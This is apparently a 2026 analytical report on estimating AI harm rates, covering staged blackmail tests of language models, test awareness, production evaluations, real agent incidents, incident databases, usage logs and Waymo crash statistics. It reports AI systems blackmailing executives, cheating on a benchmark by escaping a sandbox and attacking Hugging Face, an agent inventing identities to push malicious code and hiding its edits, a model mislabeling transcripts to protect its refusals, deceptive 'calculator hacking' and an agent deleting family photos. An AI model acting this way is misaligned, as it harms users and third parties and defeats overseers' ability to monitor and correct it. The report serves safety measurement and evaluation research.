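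In a further experiment, a notice instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Of 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real in 107 and blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in a test in 324 and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. It took no position in the other 69. Tests may therefore understate how harmfully such a model would behave in real use. But the two conclusions were not randomly assigned, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The notice itself also changed the model's behaviour. Even if the model had blackmailed Johnson in all 69 undecided runs, its overall rate would be 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice.

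### What a 96% blackmail rate supports

The experiment clearly supports the claim that such behaviour is possible. A single reproducible transcript would be enough, and the experiment produced hundreds, from models by different developers.

The scenario only partly supports the claim that a model is likely to act this way when somebody is about to replace it. The rates are accurate for those exact prompts, but the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Small changes also had large effects on the rates. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed its conflicting goal, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. Claude Opus 4 leaked blueprints in between 2% and 84% of runs, depending on which of eight goals it had. Other staged tests are just as sensitive. In Apollo Research's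 *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a more strongly worded goal raised GPT-5's deception rate on one test from 3.4% to 21%. Someone planning to replace an email agent has reason to expect trouble, but can't use these rates to estimate how likely it is.

The experiment does not support any claim about how often blackmail occurs in ordinary use. Let $S$ be the event that a working session contains the staged combination of threat, motive and secret, and $B$ the event that the agent attempts blackmail. The rate in use is

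$$r = P(S)\,P(B\mid S) + P(\text{not }S)\,P(B\mid\text{not }S).$$

The experiment estimates $P(B\mid S)$ for one version of $S$ and gives no information about $P(S)$. If one session in ten million contained the combination, a 96% blackmail rate would add roughly one attempt per ten million sessions. The control runs barely constrain the last term because, by the rule of three, a clean result in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Anthropic claimed no rate, knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time, and thought its exact scenarios unlikely to occur.

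### How 2026 models behave

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Such a score is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the developer trained it on imitations of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly zero blackmail after training on invented scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios very similar to its tests, the misalignment rate on those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the model's values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller and quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

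New scenarios are therefore more informative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents several, with 20 runs for each model. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment its team has ordered. In another, the founder of a failing company wants help with paperwork that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent discovers that its employer is misreporting a safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter. The table shows, for some of the models, how many of the 20 runs involved each kind of harm.

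| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Openly interfered without permission | Tampered with the founder's records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

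These counts are not a ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted each scenario to particular models. A low count may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make that model fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model with no failures in 20 could still fail about one time in seven.

Developers' own assessments are broader and more favourable. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, Anthropic reports no new concerning properties in the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows its developer's intentions. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the previous Sonnet on most alignment measures, including risky behaviour that the model starts by itself.

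### The case for staging the worst case

Worst-case tests produce evidence before the system can harm anyone. Anthropic knew of no real victims when it found the blackmail, and it changed its training afterwards.

Attackers are another reason to test worst cases. Field data from ordinary customers estimate the average chance of harm across their inputs. An attacker looks for an input with a high chance of harm and uses it as often as he likes, so his success depends on something closer to the maximum. A system can have an average chance of harm of one in a million and still fail every time on the input he finds.

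Some harms are also too rare to find in ordinary traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026). A sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. Testers who can guess what situation triggers the failure can write that situation and run it a hundred times. If the first real occurrence would kill thousands of people, guessing is better than waiting, even though most guesses will be wrong.

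A company does not always need to know how often blackmail happens before it takes precautions. Anthropic recommends that a person approve any irreversible action an agent takes, and that companies weigh what information an agent can reach against what the people it deals with need to know. For an agent with access to everyone's email, those precautions are worth taking even if blackmail turns out to be extremely rare.

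### Why passing does not cover milder conditions

Good behavior under extreme pressure implies safety under ordinary pressure only if the conditions an AI system faces lie on a single scale, so that $h(x)\le h(w)$ whenever $x$ is milder than the worst case $w$. Engineers can reason this way about bridges because load lies on such a scale and more of it is always worse. A bridge that holds twice the heaviest traffic will therefore hold normal traffic.

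The 2026 results suggest that a model's behavior in one scenario doesn't predict its behavior in another. Grok 4.3 interfered with the laboratory experiment in only three of 20 runs, the fewest of any Claude rival, yet it tampered with the founder's records in 19. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and tampered in six. An agent that does whatever its user wants is unlikely to sabotage him, but for the same reason it may help him cheat his investors. This kind of ordinary misuse can happen without a threat of replacement or a conflicting goal, so a test that adds more of both will not detect it.

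Overreliance is even further from the staged scenario, because the test doesn't include a pharmacist who has stopped checking the assistant's answers. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most consequential failures look like normal work, spread across several components, build up over time, and weaken the checks that would have caught them. For example, an agent with a persistent memory may store a false statement in one session and treat it as fact in later ones. No matter how hostile a test is, it can't detect this error, or harms that build up over months of conversation, if each run starts with an empty memory.

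OpenAI found a less dramatic example in ChatGPT. Some models used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found this "calculator hacking" in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. This small deception happened during routine work, without any user threatening or tempting the model, and a perfect score on a blackmail safety test would not have predicted it.

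### Are the scenarios too contrived?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and co-authors compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and co-authors see the same problems in scheming research.

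The blackmail experiment is open to part of this criticism. Anthropic's account relies on quotations from the models' written reasoning and describes the models as calculating and choosing harm. But the models may just have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, where a story that opens with a deadline, a rival and a guilty secret usually leads to blackmail. Anthropic concedes that placing so many important facts side by side may have pushed the models towards using all of them. If the models were continuing a story, they might behave differently in a real inbox, where the affair would be one message among thousands.

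The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is weaker here, because the experiment had control conditions and tested 16 models 100 times each. Even if the agent was only acting out a story, an executive who receives its threat is no better off. Real cases have also begun to look less far-fetched. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. The criticism is valid against claims about what models want and how often they misbehave, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that they can misbehave.

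*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence, partly because the models that grade the tests closely resemble the model being tested. An experiment by Lynch and colleagues shows why this could matter. They asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. With an explicit option to decline, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7%. Four models from other developers got between 1% and 14% wrong under the original prompt, but the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally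 important, so the other models may mislabel transcripts about different issues. A developer that uses a related model to grade a test should at least have people check a sample.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI accepts that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Researchers measure it mostly by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that the situation is a test. In 2025, Apollo Research found such statements about alignment testing in 14% of GPT-5's runs. The trade publication Forkast reports later Apollo figures of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly higher than for earlier models. The trend is hard to interpret because a falling rate can mean that a model recognises fewer tests or mentions them less often.

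A more direct method is to ask a model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Williams and colleagues did this with a fresh copy of GPT-5.2. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to give most of the tests away. This method measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it noticed during the test. In GPT-5.2's own reasoning, explicit awareness of being tested appeared in 26.8% of runs on a set of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

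Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test therefore explains part of the 0% result, but 7% isn't the true rate either, since altering a model's internals may have other effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows no such pattern. It secretly altered the experiment in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the eight in which it didn't.

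### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to test models on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI researchers described these "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues have since developed them into a way of forecasting harm rates. They take a random sample of conversations with an older model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, and the rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in real traffic, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

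The new models also could not easily distinguish these conversations from real use, because most of each conversation was real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% it classified as tests in actual traffic.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.4 Thinking* that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. The error rates also predicted change poorly. Among 13 cases in which a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 and the existing tests in seven.

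The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that forecast in eight of 11 such categories. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

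The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. If the pharmacy's forecast of one harmful dose in 100,000 conversations were too low by the same factor, the real rate would be more than one in 5,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They revised their method after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real-world results.

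The forecasts leave out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Each one covers only the model's next reply and counts bad replies rather than outcomes. Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private data, but Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts based on a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

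Developers can also build tests from known failures. OpenAI turned incidents with a long-running model into adversarial tests, and reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests combine the pressure of a staged scenario with a situation that has occurred, but developers can build them only after somebody has observed the failure.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with a coding agent. At first, another model that compared real and simulated sessions misidentified the simulated one as real only 11.6% of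 the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool use. These rates measure how realistic the simulation is, but a realistic simulation can still wrongly predict what agents will do at work.

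## AI agents in 2026: incidents, usage logs and missing denominators

In July 2026, AI agents in two separate cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations and people. By then customers were using similar agents to write software, tidy files and send payments. The attacks show what agents can do once they reach real systems, but not how often agents harm somebody in ordinary use. Calculating that rate also requires a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and developers hold most of those counts.

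### Two tests that reached real systems

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they used a shared software store to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Some then searched other companies' systems for solutions. At Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

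OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. They think the attack's main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

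OpenAI could not have learned all of this from a simulation, which contains only the flaws its builders know about. It had tested the sandbox, the isolated computer in which each agent worked, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. They also faced defenders who did not know a test was under way. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

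The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

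### Why the test rates do not transfer

Ten of the 122 runs (8%) contained unsanctioned actions, but the rate varied widely between models. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained them, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Those five models had only about nine runs each, and a model that took unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of taking none in nine runs.

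The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. At OpenAI, the 700 attackers were among tens of thousands of agents the company had started for the test, and one of them set up a message board that brought them together. Treating each agent as a separate trial would overstate the evidence, just as counting each near-duplicate prompt in AdvBench separately would.

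Both organisations had also removed protections that customers normally have. AISI had given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Mistakes in some of its prompts made it appear to the agent that the task had no legitimate solution, though in other runs agents misbehaved even with everything they needed to solve it. OpenAI ran its agents under reduced safeguards. It later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that this can be more than 100 times rarer when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

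That 100 is not reliable enough to use as a conversion factor, because it comes from the developer's own test of one kind of behaviour, and the word "can" allows for smaller reductions. The figure is still a good reason not to apply a rate from either incident to a customer whose agent sorts invoices.

Ordinary use also has hazards that a hacking test leaves out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a person who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to clean up a computer desktop. The person could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared. The agent was not attacking anyone or attempting an impossible task, so neither the breach at Hugging Face nor AISI's runs would help estimate how often such deletions happen.

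### Harm that surfaces late

An agent at OpenAI left the first note for other agents on May 12. A team at the company noticed the messages and some unauthorised internet access in late May. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident because agents had crashed the software store, but those leading the response did not know the agents were using it to exchange messages. Staff repaired the store and restarted the tests. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

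OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident with this behaviour in mind. AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before an alert about anonymised internet traffic exposed them. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

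Some incidents take longer to come to light. One in June, involving an AI agent and a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, became known only in August. Anyone who had assessed the agent's record at the end of July would have counted June as free of incidents. The latest months in any incident record tend to look safer than they were, because some of the harm has not yet been discovered. Anyone making a claim about a twelve-month period therefore needs to wait some time after it ends.

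Developers can also start with a small group of users who are likely to notice problems early. In July 2026 OpenAI published an account of a limited internal deployment of a long-running model, and the incidents there became material for the adversarial tests described in the previous section. The deployment gave OpenAI evidence from real work before customers were exposed to the model. But an AI company's staff are probably better than most customers at spotting a misbehaving agent, and a limited deployment is too small to rule out rare harms.

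### From reports to a harm rate

If customers use an agent in 10 million sessions over a year and the company that sells it receives 20 reports of harm, the reported rate is one in 500,000 sessions. The actual rate of harm is the same only if somebody noticed and reported every harm.

The number of reports to expect depends on three quantities:

$$R = E \times h \times d$$

Here $R$ is the number of reports, $E$ is the exposure, $h$ is the harm rate, and $d$ is the detection rate, the share of harmful sessions that somebody notices and reports. Solving for the harm rate gives $h = R/(E \times d)$. If people report 1% of harmful sessions, 20 reports imply 2,000 harmful sessions.

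| Detection rate | Harmful sessions implied by 20 reports | Harm rate in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 20 | 1 in 500,000 |

Uncertainty about the detection rate affects the estimated number of harms much more than chance does. If the 20 reports are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of reports runs from about 12 to 31, a factor of 2.5. Changing the assumed detection rate from 1% to 20% changes the estimated number of harms by a factor of 20. A company that wants a better estimate should therefore find out what share of harms is reported to it before collecting reports for another year.

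The equation also applies when there are no reports. With a detection rate of 1%, 10 million sessions without a report provide about as much evidence as 100,000 thoroughly checked sessions. By the rule of three, the harm rate could still be as high as one in 33,000.

This version assumes that every report is true and that no two describe the same event. It also uses one detection rate for all harms, although a missing photo folder is easier to notice than a wrong figure on the fortieth page of a spreadsheet. A company would do better to calculate the rate separately for each kind of harm. It may have no idea what $d$ is for the subtle ones, in which case it can't calculate their rate from the reports.

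### What incident databases count

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory, which collects cases of AI systems acting against their users' intentions. An earlier study by the Centre, summarised in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), found nearly 700 cases, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission. According to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the observatory recorded 306 cases in July 2026, up 94% from June, and a total of 1,664 by August.

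The observatory depends on posts on X. It counts a case only if a user notices it, blames the AI system and posts about it there. A bank whose agent has paid the wrong supplier probably won't disclose the error unless the law requires it. People may also post more when the subject is in the news, as it was after Hugging Face's disclosure in July.

The near-doubling of cases from June to July could have several causes. If people used agents 30% more in July and were 50% more likely to post about a bad experience, the number of cases would rise by 95% ($1.3 \times 1.5 = 1.95$) with no change in the harm rate. These percentages are hypothetical because nobody has published the real ones. The harm rate may well have risen too, since developers released more capable agents during the year, but the count can't show whether it did. The count also includes cases in which a system lied or ignored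 an instruction, even if nobody was harmed.

Incident databases also cannot easily confirm one another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses software to write summaries and labels from news articles. Its entry for the July surge, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), summarises coverage of the observatory's figures, so anyone who cites both is citing the same evidence twice. METR has a separate list of 44 incidents with agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Estimating the observatory's detection rate from the share of those 44 that also appear in its records would give too high a figure, because a case that attracts enough attention for one list is likely to attract enough for the other.

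The databases are more useful for deciding what to test. The observatory's cases include agents that invented their user's consent and others that imitated the user's writing style to produce destructive commands. A developer can write tests for both behaviors, and a single report of either is enough reason to do so.

### What usage logs add

A developer's logs record how much its AI agents are used, which incident databases do not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, both in its coding agent, Claude Code, and in software that other firms had built on them. A turn in Claude Code is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, as TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half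 of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports.

Those lengths make the choice of denominator important. An agent that works for 45 minutes has far more opportunities to delete something than one that works for 45 seconds, yet each counts as one turn. If users give agents longer tasks, the harm rate per turn can rise while the rate per action stays the same. A company could report the harm rate per session, per action or per hour, and one could rise while another falls.

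The logs also show how people supervise agents. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn this off. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

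Experienced users may interrupt more often because they have stopped checking each step and watch for trouble instead. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so interruptions are needed mainly when the agent runs freely. If so, more interruptions don't mean closer supervision. The comparison may also involve different people, because users who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session. Or experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. To separate these explanations, a study would have to follow the same users over time and check what the agent did when they weren't looking.

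*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent, and that the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. Anthropic had found the opposite, that Claude pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The two samples may differ in users and tasks. In *SWE-chat*, users also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, so most of their supervision took place after the agent had finished, when they could still fix a badly named variable but could not prevent the deletion of a database.

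Requiring approval before an agent acts should catch such cases, but only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announces that on several plans the agent will no longer ask each time. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. It also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so the company has a commercial interest in the test results.

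The 97% alone doesn't show that review fails. Suppose a user receives 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and refuses 30. Those 30 may include all ten harmful requests or none. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and then testing them directly. As with the positive control in red-teaming, the tester plants known errors, in this case materially wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is about 30%.

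### Counting tools instead of sessions

Researchers without access to a developer's logs can look for public evidence of agent use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, used a language model to sort them into tools that only read information, tools that analyse it, and tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with the classification 81% of the time on a sample of the tools.

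The share of downloads going to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser. The number of published packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A read-only agent may mislead its user, and the ability to pay adds the risk that it empties an account. A harm rate measured in early 2025 would therefore be a poor guide to the harm from agents a year later.

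The study still doesn't supply a denominator, because it counts downloads, and an agent may use a downloaded tool a million times or never. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. The figures leave out private copies and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Stein therefore relies on trends and shares rather than absolute numbers, and proposes the method as an early signal of where regulators should ask for better data.

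Even the trend in downloads helps in interpreting the incident counts. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, an average increase of nearly 50% a month. If use grew even half as fast in the summer, a large rise in reported incidents would not be surprising, even if the harm rate stayed constant.

### Who holds the logs and what outsiders can check

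An agent's developer usually has the most complete record of what it did, and customers often have much less. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 12 either give users no way to monitor their usage or only notify them when they reach a limit. The consequences of an agent's actions may appear in someone else's records, as they did at Hugging Face, so a developer can have excellent data on exposure and still know little about harm.

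Outsiders who want to study how people use AI systems can read what developers publish or turn to public collections of conversations, which Anthropic says lean towards casual use. Anthropic has also run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies and ran them on Claude's usage data through the company's analysis tool. The institutions could choose the questions, but they still depended on Anthropic for the data and the software that analysed it.

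Some usage datasets are large enough to put a low upper bound on how often a harm occurs. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If somebody had checked each session for one kind of harm and found none, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 133,000. But the study examined how much expertise people need to direct the agent, so it doesn't provide a harm rate.

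Wijk and colleagues investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, but their access was limited. They spent six days at the company, received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI also gave them more data when they asked. They could not run the model that had led the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though they report that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their mandate did not include determining whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

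The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also admit choosing their words carefully, partly because a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

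METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse those models' training data, which would help explain why an agent misbehaved. To estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, outsiders would also need the developer's session counts and permission to check a random sample of sessions that nobody had complained about.

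## Waymo's driverless taxis: crash rates, recalls and new roads

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now sells taxi rides in cars without a human driver. Better safety data is public for these cars than for any AI agent, because US rules require Waymo to report crashes and the company chooses to publish its mileage. Anyone can therefore calculate a harm rate for the cars and compare it with the rate for human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

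### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports it must file with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers must report a crash to the police.

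Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so Waymo compares only more serious ones: those that injure anyone, those that set off an airbag, and those in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. It includes injuries to people outside its cars and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It divides the number of crashes by its driverless miles.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from state databases of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that compared its vehicles with the rate for crashes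 would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Waymo next adjusts for where its cars drive. Dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, and its taxis go where customers want rides. If $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in area $i$ and $b_i$ is the human crash rate there, the human benchmark is

$$b = \sum_i w_i b_i.$$

The last step corrects the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. Waymo does not apply it to serious injuries or airbags. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities, but even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

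The comparison still can't account for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, as Waymo acknowledges, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars do.

### Results to June 2026

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag was also 82% lower. Waymo (2026) describes the 841 as people who avoided an injury, but the figure is the difference between two estimates, and no one can identify those people.

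Waymo's cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer, which works out to about three crashes instead of 58. Three is a small count, but the difference is too large to be chance. If the benchmark for human drivers is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

Most of the improvement comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Earlier results were similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark.

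Comparing successive editions of the data also gives a rough check on recent performance. In December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, the reduction in serious crashes that Waymo published implied that its cars had had three. The June 2026 figure still implied three, so the cars apparently had none in the 100 million miles between. But the count may miss recent serious crashes, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, and the newest crashes are the most likely to lack one.

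San Francisco has a large effect on the overall figure. It accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because the human benchmark there is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at 73%. But the result depends heavily on the benchmark, which is a good reason for somebody else to calculate one.

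### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines*. To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the account of every automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

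Three researchers began with 1,692 records filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, which left 736. Two researchers had to agree on each case, and if they didn't, all three discussed it. They judged that people would or might have reported only 22% of these crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

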